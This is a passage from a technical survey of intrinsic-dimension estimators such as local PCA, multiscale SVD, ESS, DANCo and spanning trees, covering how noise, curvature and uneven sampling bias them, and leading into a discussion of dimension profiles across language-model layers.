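PCA can estimate intrinsic dimension when applied to a small neighbourhood of a point. A smooth manifold is nearly flat at small scales, so the point's neighbours lie near the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold there. If the manifold is $d$-dimensional, $d$ of the variances should be large and the others small. The estimate is the number of large variances per neighbourhood, averaged over many points.

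The result depends on how large a variance must be to count. Suppose a neighbourhood in three-dimensional space has the variances 1, 0.5 and 0.05 again. Fukunaga and Olsen's rule keeps every direction whose variance exceeds 5% of the largest. The third variance is exactly at that threshold, so a tiny increase would change the estimate from two to three. Kaiser's rule keeps variances above the mean, which is 0.517 here, and returns one. Jolliffe's version lowers the threshold to 70% of the mean and returns two. If the same neighbourhood lay in a space with 4,096 coordinates, the mean would drop to about 0.0004, and Kaiser's and Jolliffe's rules would both return three.

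Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a way to avoid the threshold. If points fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, the variance along each of its $d$ directions is $1/(d+2)$, which is 1/3 on a line and 1/4 in a plane. One can divide the observed variances by the squared radius of the neighbourhood, then choose the dimension whose predicted variances match them best. A newer variant, curvature-adjusted PCA, accounts for the variance that curvature moves out of the tangent directions.

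Benchmark results for local PCA conflict. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that it often beat most alternatives with the 5% rule alone. Binnie and colleagues obtained correct dimensions on nearly every test manifold, but they attribute this mainly to being able to tune the threshold to a known answer, and warn that other settings can give badly wrong estimates. In a third benchmark, described below, local PCA had the largest average error of ten methods. The dimension of a feature inside a language model isn't known in advance, so the threshold can't be tuned to it, and the less favourable results are the better guide.

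### Multiscale singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the matrix calculation behind PCA. In *Multiscale Estimation of Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data Sets*, Little, Jung and Maggioni (2009) proposed repeating SVD in balls of increasing radius $r$ around each point and observing how each singular value grows. The singular values grow differently for directions along the manifold, directions created by its curvature and directions that contain only noise.

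For example, on a circle of radius 1, points within distance $r$ of a chosen point have positions along the tangent from about $-r$ to $r$, so their variance in that direction is about $r^2/3$. At distance $s$, the circle has bent away from the tangent by about $s^2/2$, which contributes a variance of about $r^4/45$ in the perpendicular direction. Doubling $r$ multiplies the tangent variance by 4 and the curvature variance by 16. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds about $\sigma^2$ in every direction at any $r$. The singular values scale as the square roots of these variances, so they grow in proportion to $r$ for tangent directions and to $r^2$ for curvature directions, and stay near $\sigma$ for noise directions.

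These rates limit the useful range of radii. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the noise variance is 0.0025. At $r = 0.1$ the tangent variance is 0.0033, barely above the noise. At $r = 0.5$ it is 0.083, far above both the noise and the curvature variance of 0.0014. At $r = 1$ the curvature variance is roughly 0.02, which is also well above the noise, so a simple count of large variances would give 2. The ball must also contain enough points to estimate the variances, which favours larger radii. If the manifold bends sharply relative to the noise, there may be no radius that satisfies all three conditions.

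Little and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 points from a nine-dimensional sphere in 100-dimensional space. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate moved each point by about 1, the sphere's radius. No pattern was visible in small balls. In larger balls, nine singular values separated from the rest, a tenth grew slowly because of curvature, and the other 90 flattened out at the noise level. At the largest radii, the gap after the tenth value was larger than the gap after the ninth. The same plot therefore shows both the intrinsic dimension, 9, and the span dimension, 10.

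Little and colleagues prove that a number of points in each ball roughly proportional to the intrinsic dimension $d$ is enough for the method, whereas methods based on volume growth need a ball of twice the radius to contain $2^d$ times as many points. This guarantee applies to points inside a ball of usable radius. If curvature forces that radius to be small, getting enough points into such balls across a high-dimensional manifold can still take a very large sample.

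*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a simple procedure. It averages the singular values over many centres, keeps those that still rise fast enough at large radii, and discards any whose growth has a clearly positive quadratic term. On the internal vectors of an image generator trained on wild animal pictures, the procedure gave a dimension of 5 and found no significant curvature. The true dimension is unknown, so the clear gap in the singular values supports this estimate but doesn't confirm it.

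### Angles between neighbours

Two random directions in a plane can form any angle with equal probability, but in a space with many dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. The spread of the angles therefore contains information about dimension. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses it by drawing lines from the centre of a neighbourhood to pairs of points in it. For each pair, the method takes the area of the triangle formed by the two lines and divides it by the area the triangle would have if they met at a right angle. The result is the sine of the angle between them. Binnie and colleagues give its expected value for points spread evenly in a $d$-dimensional ball as

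$$s_d = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)^2}{\Gamma\bigl((d+1)/2\bigr)\,\Gamma\bigl((d-1)/2\bigr)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial function to fractions. On a line the value is 0, since all angles are 0 or 180 degrees. It is 0.637 in a plane, 0.785 in three dimensions, 0.946 in ten and 0.995 in a hundred. ESS averages the observed sines, giving more weight to pairs far from the centre, and interpolates between these values. An average of 0.70, for example, gives a dimension of about 2.4. A more general version replaces triangles with shapes that have more corners.

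ESS estimates intrinsic dimension only if the neighbourhoods are small. On a short arc of a circle, the points lie close to a single line through their centre, so the sines of the angles between their directions are close to 0 and the estimate is close to 1. If the neighbourhood is the entire circle, the directions from the centre are spread evenly around the plane, so the average sine is 0.637 and the estimate is 2, the span dimension. A related estimator called ABID averages the squared cosines between neighbour directions, which equal $1/d$ on average in a flat $d$-dimensional neighbourhood, and takes the reciprocal. Apart from the treatment of pairs that match a neighbour with itself, this is a variance method, the participation ratio, applied to the neighbour directions after scaling them all to length 1.

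Domenichelli and colleagues chose ESS as their main estimator for three language models, Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. They first tried it on a synthetic Gaussian cloud with 100 dimensions. ESS underestimated the dimension in very small neighbourhoods, while MLE underestimated it substantially. On the language models, MLE again gave lower estimates than ESS and changed less from layer to layer. The researchers expected the methods to agree on patterns across layers and texts, but not on the numbers. They used large neighbourhoods, so curvature may account for part of the ESS estimates.

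Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on five criteria, and only ESS did well on four of them. It needed little tuning and few points, varied little between samples and remained accurate above dimension 6. No method did consistently well on the fifth criterion, performance on strongly curved or unevenly sampled manifolds.

### Calibration against simulated data: MiND and DANCo

Distance-based estimators tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high. One can correct for this without deriving a formula by running the estimator on simulated data with a known dimension and the same number of points. If a sample of unknown dimension gives a raw estimate of 15, and simulated 20-dimensional samples of the same size also give 15, then 20 is the better estimate.

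The MiND estimators (for "minimum neighbour distance") start from the ratio $\rho = r_1/r_{k+1}$ of the distances to the nearest neighbour and to neighbour $k+1$. The volume argument behind TwoNN extends to the $k$ neighbours inside the larger ball and gives this ratio the density

$$g(\rho) = k\,d\,\rho^{d-1}\,(1-\rho^d)^{k-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1 .$$

MiND-ML estimates $d$ by maximum likelihood, and with $k = 1$ it uses the reciprocal of TwoNN's ratio. MiND-KL compares the observed distances with simulated ones.

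DANCo ("dimensionality from angle and norm concentration") uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances. It summarises the angles by their mean and concentration, the parameters of a bell-shaped distribution on the circle. The concentration grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. For every candidate dimension $m$, DANCo samples as many points from an $m$-dimensional ball as there are in the data. It computes a distance-based estimate, a mean angle and a concentration for both the sample and the data. It then compares the two using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. DANCo calculates one divergence for distances and one for angles, and selects the $m$ with the smallest sum.

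Simulation also matters for the angles. In a flat neighbourhood with plenty of points, the mean angle is 90 degrees in every dimension. If the dimension rises while the number of points stays fixed, the points become nearly equally far apart, so any three form a nearly equilateral triangle and the mean angle falls towards 60 degrees. The mean angle in the simulated balls falls in the same way.

In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) kept DANCo's two mismatches separate to find out how much each contributes. They also tried removing differences in mean angle from the comparison, and replacing the MiND ratio with the GRIDE ratio, which did worse on clean data and better on noisy data. Their main test used 24 synthetic manifolds of known dimension, with 20 samples from each. The table shows eight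 of the ten estimators they compared. The average error is the distance between a manifold's mean estimate and its true dimension, as a percentage of the true dimension. The last column counts individual estimates.

| Estimator | Average error | Estimates more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| DANCo | 6.3% | 14% |
| TwoNN | 11.1% | 44% |
| MiND-ML | 13.6% | 54% |
| MLE | 18.8% | 60% |
| ESS | 20.2% | 42% |
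| MADA | 28.7% | 59% |
| Correlation dimension | 38.2% | 66% |
| Local PCA | 49.8% | 63% |

Most of DANCo's accuracy comes from the calibrated distances. On the 14 manifolds where Huang and colleagues could compare all versions, distances alone gave an average error of 10.1%, angles alone 15.9%, and both together 8.6%. Distance estimates tend to be too low and angle estimates too high, so their errors partly cancel. The comparison excludes the other ten manifolds because Huang and colleagues' implementation returns any preliminary distance estimate of 5 or less without calibrating it. For low-dimensional features such as a circle or a helix, this version of DANCo is therefore an uncalibrated distance estimator.

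The benchmark may also overstate the method's accuracy. Binnie and colleagues describe the manifolds in the same software package as deformed spheres and cubes, which are somewhat like the balls that DANCo simulates. They object to the assumption that raw estimates are always too low. MLE with large neighbourhoods gave values above 6 on SO(4), the six-dimensional manifold of rotations in four-dimensional space, but below 6 on a six-dimensional sphere. A correction learned from balls would make the error on SO(4) worse. No one knows whether a feature manifold in a language model is more like SO(4) or the sphere.

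Calibration also takes a lot of computation. Without an upper limit on the candidate dimensions, DANCo would have to simulate 4,096 data sets for activations with 4,096 coordinates. Huang and colleagues instead precomputed smooth curves through a grid of simulations. With 500 points and candidate dimensions up to 400, an estimate then took less than a second.

### Spanning trees and persistent homology

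A minimum spanning tree connects all points of a sample with the smallest possible total length of edges and contains no loops. If $n$ points cover a $d$-dimensional manifold, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ edges of about that length, so its total length grows as

$$L(n) \approx C\, n^{(d-1)/d} .$$

On a curve, the tree's total length hardly changes as points are added, because the tree follows the curve. On a surface it grows as $\sqrt n$, and in ten dimensions as $n^{0.9}$. To estimate $d$, one computes the tree for subsamples of several sizes, plots $\log L$ against $\log n$, and fits a line. A slope of $m$ gives $d = 1/(1-m)$. An uneven density changes the constant $C$ but not the slope, if the sample is large enough.

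The estimate is the same as a dimension from persistent homology, a set of methods for describing the shape of data across scales. The simplest form, degree 0, grows a ball around every point and records the scales at which separate clusters merge. The gaps that close at these mergers are the edges of the minimum spanning tree. A common generalisation raises every edge length to a power $\alpha$ before summing, which changes the formula to $d = \alpha/(1-m)$. Binnie and colleagues obtained reasonable results with $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives short edges more influence.

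Both versions estimate intrinsic dimension and become unstable when it is high. If the fitted slope is 0.01 too large, an estimate of 2 becomes 2.04, 10 becomes 11.1, and 50 becomes 100. At a true dimension above 100, the same error makes the estimate negative. Subsampling also changes the neighbourhood scale, as it does for TwoNN. A straight line on the log-log plot therefore means that the estimated dimension is stable across scales, like a plateau in a GRIDE scale analysis, while a bend means that the dimension depends on scale.

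In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) argue for spanning trees because image researchers often have about as many samples as coordinates, and because trees tolerate samples that break the Poisson model, such as evenly spaced points on a helix. Across 33 vision models trained without labels, those with a lower estimated dimension tended to classify images more accurately, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The estimate is therefore useful for ranking vision models, but a consistently biased estimate could produce the same ranking.

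### Comparing the estimators

Unless otherwise noted, the sample sizes in this table come from tests by Binnie and colleagues on manifolds with fewer than six dimensions.

| Method | Target | Main assumptions | Sample needs | Choices to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PCA with a variance threshold | Span dimension | Directions below the threshold don't matter | More points than directions | Share of variance, centring |
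| Stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank | Soft count of span dimension | A direction's variance reflects its importance | More points than directions | Formula, centring |
| Local PCA | Intrinsic dimension | Neighbourhoods are nearly flat | 2,500 to 5,000 points | Neighbourhood size, threshold |
| Multiscale SVD | Intrinsic dimension, with span dimension visible at large radii | Some radii are above the noise and below the curvature | In theory, points per ball roughly proportional to $d$ | Range of radii, growth thresholds |
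| TwoNN, GRIDE | Intrinsic dimension | Independent points, constant density and little curvature nearby | 625 to 1,250 points | Trimming or neighbour ranks |
| MLE | Intrinsic dimension | Same as TwoNN, over larger neighbourhoods | 2,500 to 5,000 points | Number of neighbours, kind of mean |
| ESS | Intrinsic dimension in small neighbourhoods, span dimension in large ones | Neighbours fill a flat ball evenly | 625 to 1,250 points | Neighbourhood size |
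| DANCo | Intrinsic dimension | Data behave like the simulated balls | Designed for small samples in high dimensions | Number of neighbours, largest candidate |
| Spanning tree, persistent homology | Intrinsic dimension | Length follows the growth law at the sizes used | 625 to 1,250 points, split into subsamples | Subsample sizes, power $\alpha$ |

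## How noise, curvature and sampling density bias the estimates

These estimators assume noise-free points, a nearly flat manifold and a dense sample. Activations satisfy none of these conditions exactly, and the resulting error can be many times larger than the true dimension. The direction of the error is usually predictable, and its size depends on the neighbourhood scale.

### Noise raises estimates at short range

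The usual model of noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $D$ coordinates. (For a single feature in a language model, much of this noise would come from other active features.) Take two points on the manifold, separated by a vector $\mathbf r$ of length $r$, and let $\boldsymbol\eta$ be the difference between their errors. In the noisy data, the square of the distance between them is

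$$|\mathbf r + \boldsymbol\eta|^2 = |\boldsymbol\eta|^2 + r^2 + 2\,\boldsymbol\eta \cdot \mathbf r .$$

The final term averages zero. Each coordinate of $\boldsymbol\eta$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the first term averages $2D\sigma^2$. Two points that would coincide without noise therefore end up about $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ apart.

Neighbouring points among 500 spread along a circle of radius 1 are about 0.013 apart. If the circle lies in a space with 32 coordinates and the noise is 0.05 per coordinate, the noise separates neighbours by $0.05 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.4$, about 30 times their original spacing. The noise therefore largely determines which points end up closest to each other, even though it is only 5% of the radius in each coordinate.

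Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested TwoNN on spheres with these settings before applying it to small neural networks with 32 units per layer. For a true dimension of 1, TwoNN gave an estimate of 18.7. Across true dimensions from 1 to 8, its estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the networks' dimension estimates.

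The number of coordinates matters as much as the noise in each one. With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, noise of 0.01 per coordinate separates two points at the same position on the circle by about 0.91, which is almost the circle's radius. All distances between points then fall roughly between 0.9 and 2.2. By a rough calculation, TwoNN's estimate for 500 such points would be near 200.

Noise raises the estimated dimension because it brings the ratios between distances closer to 1. Without noise, a point on the 500-point circle has about 16 neighbours within a distance of 0.1 and 32 within 0.2, so doubling the distance doubles the count, as on any curve. In the 32-coordinate example, noise increases these distances to about 0.41 and 0.45. The count then doubles when the distance grows by only 8%, as it would in 8.5 dimensions.

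Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, derives the general rule. If noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, the order of the neighbours stays the same and the apparent dimension at distance $r$ is

$$d_{\text{app}} \approx d\left(1 + \frac{2D\sigma^2}{r^2}\right).$$

The estimate is twice the true dimension when $r$ equals the noise separation, and 11% too high when $r$ is three times that separation. This rule fails at very short distances, where random differences in $|\boldsymbol\eta|^2$ change which points are closest. The estimate then rises towards $D$, the number of noisy coordinates, if the sample is large enough. Adly's estimate was 18.7 rather than 32 because 500 points are too few to show 32 dimensions.

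### Curvature distorts estimates at long range

In larger neighbourhoods, a curved manifold bends further from its tangent space, and variance-based methods count the bend as an extra dimension. Most methods use a fixed number of neighbours, so a smaller sample means wider neighbourhoods and a larger effect from curvature. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew 100 noise-free samples of 500 and of 2,000 points from 18 manifolds. The table shows their average estimates for four of these manifolds, the last of which is a closed three-dimensional shape that curves through six dimensions.

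| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension | Local PCA, 500 points | Local PCA, 2,000 points | TwoNN, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | 2.99 | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Torus | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Deformed sphere | 3 | 6 | 5.83 | 3.11 | 3.05 |

With 500 points, local PCA returned almost the full span dimension of every shape. TwoNN avoided this error because it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours.

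Curvature can push distance-based estimates in either direction. On a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the share of points at a distance between $r$ and $r + dr$ from a given point is proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{4}\right)^{(d-2)/2} dr .$$

The first factor is the growth expected in a flat space, and the second is the effect of curvature. On a circle the second factor is above 1, so the number of points in a neighbourhood grows slightly faster with radius than it would in flat space, and the apparent dimension at $r = 1$ is 1.10. On the surface of an ordinary sphere the factor is exactly 1, so curvature causes no error at any radius. On spheres of three or more dimensions it is below 1, and the estimate is too low.

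Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux sampled 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere and widened the neighbourhoods from 5 to 750 points. The estimates from local PCA rose, while those from MLE and MADA fell. Changing the sphere's radius from 0.01 to 100 made no difference, because a given number of neighbours covers the same share of the sphere at any radius. Without noise, the effect of curvature depends only on the size of the neighbourhood relative to the radius of curvature.

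### The usable window

Noise sets a lower limit on the neighbourhood and curvature sets an upper one. If $R$ is the radius of curvature, a usable neighbourhood satisfies

$$\sigma\sqrt{2D} \;\ll\; r \;\ll\; R .$$

The sample must also be large enough to put several neighbours within that distance.

For a circle of radius 1, the two errors can be added up. The curvature formula gives an error of about $r^2/12$, and Capelli's rule gives $2D\sigma^2/r^2$, so

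$$d_{\text{app}} \approx 1 + \frac{r^2}{12} + \frac{2D\sigma^2}{r^2} .$$

The curvature error stays below 0.1 only if $r$ is less than about 1.1, and the noise error stays below 0.1 only if $r$ is more than $\sigma\sqrt{20D}$. Some $r$ can meet both conditions only if $\sigma$ is below about $0.245/\sqrt D$, which is 0.043 for 32 coordinates and 0.0038 for 4,096. Adly's noise level of 0.05 is slightly too high for any $r$ to meet both.

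More distant neighbours still help in that setting. The next table shows the dimension estimates GRIDE should return for 500 points on the circle if noise adds its average amount to every squared distance.

| Noise and coordinates | 50th and 100th neighbours | 100th and 200th neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 in 32 coordinates | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 in 4,096 coordinates | 5.1 | 2.3 |

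In 32 coordinates, using the 100th and 200th neighbours gives an estimate of 1.3, compared with 18.7 from TwoNN. But that neighbourhood covers 40% of the circle, so it is hardly local. In 4,096 coordinates, the same neighbours give more than twice the true dimension, and using the 200th and 400th still gives about 2.

### When more data makes the estimate worse

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a proof that, for noiseless samples from well-behaved manifolds of bounded curvature, the best possible method's worst-case probability of choosing the wrong dimension falls exponentially with the number of points. This doesn't carry over to noisy data, where a larger sample reduces the effect of curvature by bringing neighbours closer together, but also shrinks the neighbourhood towards the scale of the noise.

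Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call the conflict the noise-curvature dilemma. They added noise of up to 0.09 per coordinate to 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere in ten coordinates. All eight methods gave higher estimates, and TwoNN and DANCo, which had done well on clean data, were especially sensitive. On a smaller sphere with the same noise, the estimates got worse faster.

Their larger comparison used noise of 0.1 per coordinate. On the helix, TwoNN's average estimate rose from 1.00 without noise to 2.77 with 500 noisy points and 3.01 with 2,000, about the full number of coordinates. MLE's estimate rose only to 1.67 and 1.88, because it also uses more distant neighbours.

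Capelli's main noise test used points spread evenly through a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, placed in 100 coordinates.

| Noise per coordinate | TwoNN, 100 points | TwoNN, 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.23 | 4.85 |
| 0.002 | 4.42 | 5.67 |
| 0.005 | 4.62 | 9.54 |
| 0.01 | 5.33 | 19.26 |

At the highest noise level, the estimate was nearly correct with 100 points but almost four times too high with 100,000. This happens because noise of 0.01 in each of 100 coordinates separates points by 0.14, while the nearest neighbour in the clean data is typically 0.29 away with 100 points but only 0.07 away with 100,000.

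Capelli's rule for the apparent dimension predicts most of these numbers well. Multiplying the noise-free estimate of 4.85 by the noise factor gives 5.6 at a noise level of 0.002 and 9.6 at 0.005, close to the observed 5.67 and 9.54. At 0.01 the rule gives about 24, above the observed 19, because the noise is large enough to change the order of the neighbours.

TwoNN estimates are therefore comparable only if they come from samples of the same size. Even then, they can differ because one data set has more noise or sharper curvature than another.

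### Why high dimensions come out too low

In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. If 500 points lie on a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.9 away. At that distance, the curvature formula gives an apparent dimension of 16.1. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained 15.9 from TwoNN and 13.5 from MLE.

Edges can also lower the estimate for flat shapes. Half the volume of a 20-dimensional ball lies within 3.4% of the radius from its surface, so most neighbourhoods extend past the edge, where there are no points. TwoNN estimated a dimension of 15.5 from 500 points in such a ball.

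Collecting more data reduces the underestimate only slowly. Distances between neighbours shrink as $N^{-1/d}$, so halving them in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points. Going from 500 to 2,000 points on the 20-dimensional sphere raised TwoNN's estimate only from 15.9 to 16.7. Schulte and Rügamer show that both TwoNN and MLE underestimate by far more as the true dimension increases.

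Capelli found the same problem in simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used to test methods. The positions of its ten heavier atoms relative to each other have 24 degrees of freedom. TwoNN's estimate rose from 7.6 with 100 configurations to 15.6 with 200,000, without levelling off.

### How many dimensions a sample can reveal

In 1992 the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle derived a limit on the dimension that a sample can reveal. They considered the correlation dimension, which is based on counting close pairs. A sample of $N$ points contains about $N^2/2$ pairs. On a $d$-dimensional shape of diameter $L$, the share of pairs closer than $r$ is about $(r/L)^d$. There must be at least a few such pairs to count, so $N^2 (r/L)^d$ must be well above 1, which gives

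$$d \;<\; \frac{2 \log N}{\log (L/r)} .$$

If the scaling rule holds only when the radius $r$ is at most a tenth of the diameter, the estimated dimension cannot exceed $2\log_{10} N$. This limit is 5.4 for 500 points, 8 for 10,000 and 12 for a million. It is about half as high for a method that needs every point to have a close neighbour.

An estimate above the limit can still be nearly right. TwoNN gave 9.4 for 2,000 points on a ten-dimensional sphere, where the limit is 6.6. The sphere is so regular that the scaling rule holds fairly well far beyond a tenth of its diameter, but an analyst can't assume this for an unknown shape. Above the limit, the estimate depends on how the shape behaves at long range, and the data contain almost no evidence about its behavior at short range.

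Binnie and colleagues give another reason for caution, based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that $N$ points can be mapped into a space of about $8\varepsilon^{-2}\log N$ dimensions without changing any distance by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. For 500 points and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is about 200 dimensions. If noise distorts distances by as much as half, no analysis of the distances can distinguish 200 dimensions from 2,000.

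Noise raises the estimate and a high dimension lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise of 0.1 to the 20-dimensional sphere, TwoNN's estimate from 500 points rose from 15.9 to 20.8, which looks like an improvement. With 2,000 points, the noisy estimate rose to 22.7, further from the true dimension.

### Uneven density and uneven bending

The estimators also assume that density hardly changes within a neighbourhood. To test this, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew points from the same shapes using a strongly skewed distribution. TwoNN still gave 0.99 for the helix, but its estimates for spheres of dimension 10 and 20 fell to 5.9 and 5.7. Local PCA gave 5.8 and 5.9, so neither method could distinguish the two spheres. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that the few distant points in a sparse neighbourhood dominate its variance and hide the other directions.

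Word frequencies in ordinary text are also very uneven, so a sample of activations is unlikely to cover a feature manifold evenly. This may do little harm when the feature has one or two dimensions, but it makes a low estimate much less informative when the feature might have ten.

A manifold can also bend more in some directions than in others. Most benchmark shapes don't, but *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) introduces a set of test manifolds that do. Each point on these manifolds represents a mathematical object, such as a plane through the origin of a larger space. The manifolds look the same from every point, so changes in density or curvature from place to place can't explain the errors estimators make on them.

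| Estimator | Average error on the HomID manifolds |
|---|---|
| TwoNN | 12% |
| Local PCA | 12% |
| MLE | 19% |
| ABID | 21% |
| Correlation dimension | 75% |
| DANCo | 122% |

DANCo's accuracy varied widely between shapes, which its average doesn't show. Its errors were 13% to 19% on four of the five families, but on the fifth its estimates were about 6.5 times too high. The six methods usually did worse on these manifolds than on spheres with the same intrinsic dimension and number of coordinates.

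A sharp drop in the local PCA variances does not prove that the number of dimensions before it is the intrinsic dimension, though people often cite it as a reason to trust the estimate. On a sphere, the drop comes after the true number of dimensions, but on one of the HomID shapes, a sharp drop came in the wrong place.

Das and colleagues don't claim that uneven bending fully explains the errors. They tested several summary measures, including density, curvature and overall anisotropy, and none correlated significantly with estimator error. One of the five families was also no harder to estimate than the matching spheres. Their benchmark gives stronger evidence that accuracy on spheres doesn't transfer to other shapes than it gives for any particular cause of the errors.

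### Evenly spaced points and features with few values

TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all assume that the points are drawn at random, so that some neighbours are close together and others far apart. Mordacq and colleagues placed up to 200 evenly spaced points on a noiseless helix. TwoNN's estimate grew without limit as they added points, and MLE's converged to a wrong value.

As with evenly spaced weekdays on a circle, most ratios are exactly 1, so their logarithms are 0. Only the two end points of the helix have a different ratio, about 2. The logarithms therefore sum to about $2\log 2 = 1.39$ however many points there are, and the basic TwoNN formula returns $N/1.39$, or 144 for 200 points. MLE with 20 neighbours gives about 1.2 for points away from the ends, and a finer spacing doesn't change this. GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours gives about 1.02, because at that range the even spacing hardly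 affects the ratio.

The minimum spanning tree, which doesn't rely on the Poisson model, converged to the correct dimension of 1 in the same test.

Many features of language take only a few values, such as the seven days of the week. If the days' average activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so any neighbourhood that contains a second day is almost as wide as the radius of curvature. Even without noise, no neighbourhood is both large enough to include another day and small enough for the circle to be approximately flat within it. For the twelve months, the gap is 0.52, which is only slightly better.

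Using many activations for each day doesn't create a usable range of neighbourhood sizes, because even 70,000 activations cover only seven positions on the circle. As with repeated nouns, the nearest neighbours of one "Tuesday" are other Tuesdays, so the estimate reflects variation in context instead of the circle.

A neighbour-based estimate makes sense only if the feature has enough distinct values. A circle needs about 60 evenly spaced values for each one's tenth-nearest neighbour to lie within half a radius of it. The numbers from 0 to 99 and the character counts from 1 to 150 would be enough if they lay on a single circle, but a curve with several tighter turns needs more. Weekdays have only seven values, so the evidence for a circle has to come from elsewhere, such as the order of their averages or the number of directions those averages span.

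### Which corrections work

The simplest correction for noise is to use neighbours further away. Huang and colleagues tested when this helps by running two versions of DANCo on 24 manifolds. The original uses the MiND ratio, which involves the nearest neighbour, and the other uses GRIDE with the fifth and tenth neighbours. They expressed the noise separation as a fraction of the typical distance to the tenth neighbour.

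| Noise separation | Average error with MiND | Average error with GRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| 40% | 27.7% | 17.6% |

GRIDE was already better at 10%, where noise is barely noticeable. GRIDE slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. The test also covers only mild noise compared with the circle example. In Adly's setting, the noise separation is more than six times the distance to the tenth neighbour.

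If the sample is large, an analyst can also estimate the effect of noise and remove it. Capelli computed TwoNN on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve with one term for noise, which grows as $N^{2/d}$, and one for edges or curvature, which shrinks with $N$. For the five-dimensional cube, the fit gave a dimension of 4.98 at a noise level of 0.002 and 5.06 at 0.005. At 0.01 it gave 5.94 and matched the data poorly, because none of the samples had a neighbour distance inside the window. An analyst who didn't know the true dimension could take the poor match as a warning.

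When noise is not a problem, the same approach can correct the bias caused by a high dimension. For alanine dipeptide, whose true dimension is 24, the estimates themselves reached only 15.6, but extrapolating them to an infinite sample gave values between 23.5 and 25.3, depending on the number of terms in the formula. However, this extrapolation relies on ten very long simulations and a smooth distribution. If a feature has a limited set of values, its neighbours do not keep getting closer as the sample grows.

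DANCo corrects for the bias caused by high dimension by comparing the data with simulated samples. On the clean 20-dimensional sphere, it returned 20.1 from 500 points. Its simulations contain no noise, so it doesn't correct for noise. With noise of 0.1 in 40 coordinates, its estimate was 34.4.

Curvature-adjusted PCA gave the best results for curvature. On the deformed three-dimensional sphere with 500 points, it estimated 3.24 dimensions, while ordinary local PCA estimated 5.83. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend using it with TwoNN by default, and adding DANCo if the two disagree. Their tests on images suggest that this recommendation does not extend to data with many coordinates. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face that varied in two camera angles and the lighting, curvature-adjusted PCA estimated 25.7 dimensions, while TwoNN estimated 3.5. On handwritten images of the digit 1, for which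 researchers expect 8 to 11 dimensions, curvature-adjusted PCA estimated 84.7. This is probably because many small variances add up, which is also a problem for activations with thousands of coordinates.

The most effective way to reduce the effect of noise is to remove the coordinates that contain only noise. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the circle has a variance of about 0.5 along each of its two directions. With 500 points, PCA would find a variance of at most about 0.0015 in any other direction, so the plane of the circle is easy to identify. Projecting the points onto this plane reduces the noise separation from 0.91 to 0.02, and GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours then gives a value close to 1. PCA is less affected by the noise than neighbour distances are because it uses all the points to find each direction. But the projection only works if the feature varies more strongly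 than everything else in the data, which is rarely true of raw activations.

No correction works if the noise remaining after projection is as large as the radius of curvature, or if the feature has too few values to fill a neighbourhood smaller than that radius. Some researchers then report an effective dimension instead of the true one, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe the data at a stated scale. The term has no standard definition, so an effective dimension is only meaningful when reported with its neighbourhood scale, sample size and estimator.

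## What dimension estimates on whole layers of language models measure

Most published dimension estimates for language models describe a whole layer, not a single feature. A researcher runs thousands of texts through a model, records one activation per text at every layer, and estimates the dimension of each layer's cloud of points. The activation usually comes from the last token. The model computes each activation from the current token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. The sequence of estimates from the first layer to the last is the model's layer profile.

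### The rise and fall across layers

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured dimension profiles in OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, and much of the later work builds on them. All five models have about seven billion parameters, 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. The texts were 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection on which Pythia was trained. Each estimate used GRIDE on 10,000 sequences, most often with the 32nd and 64th neighbours.

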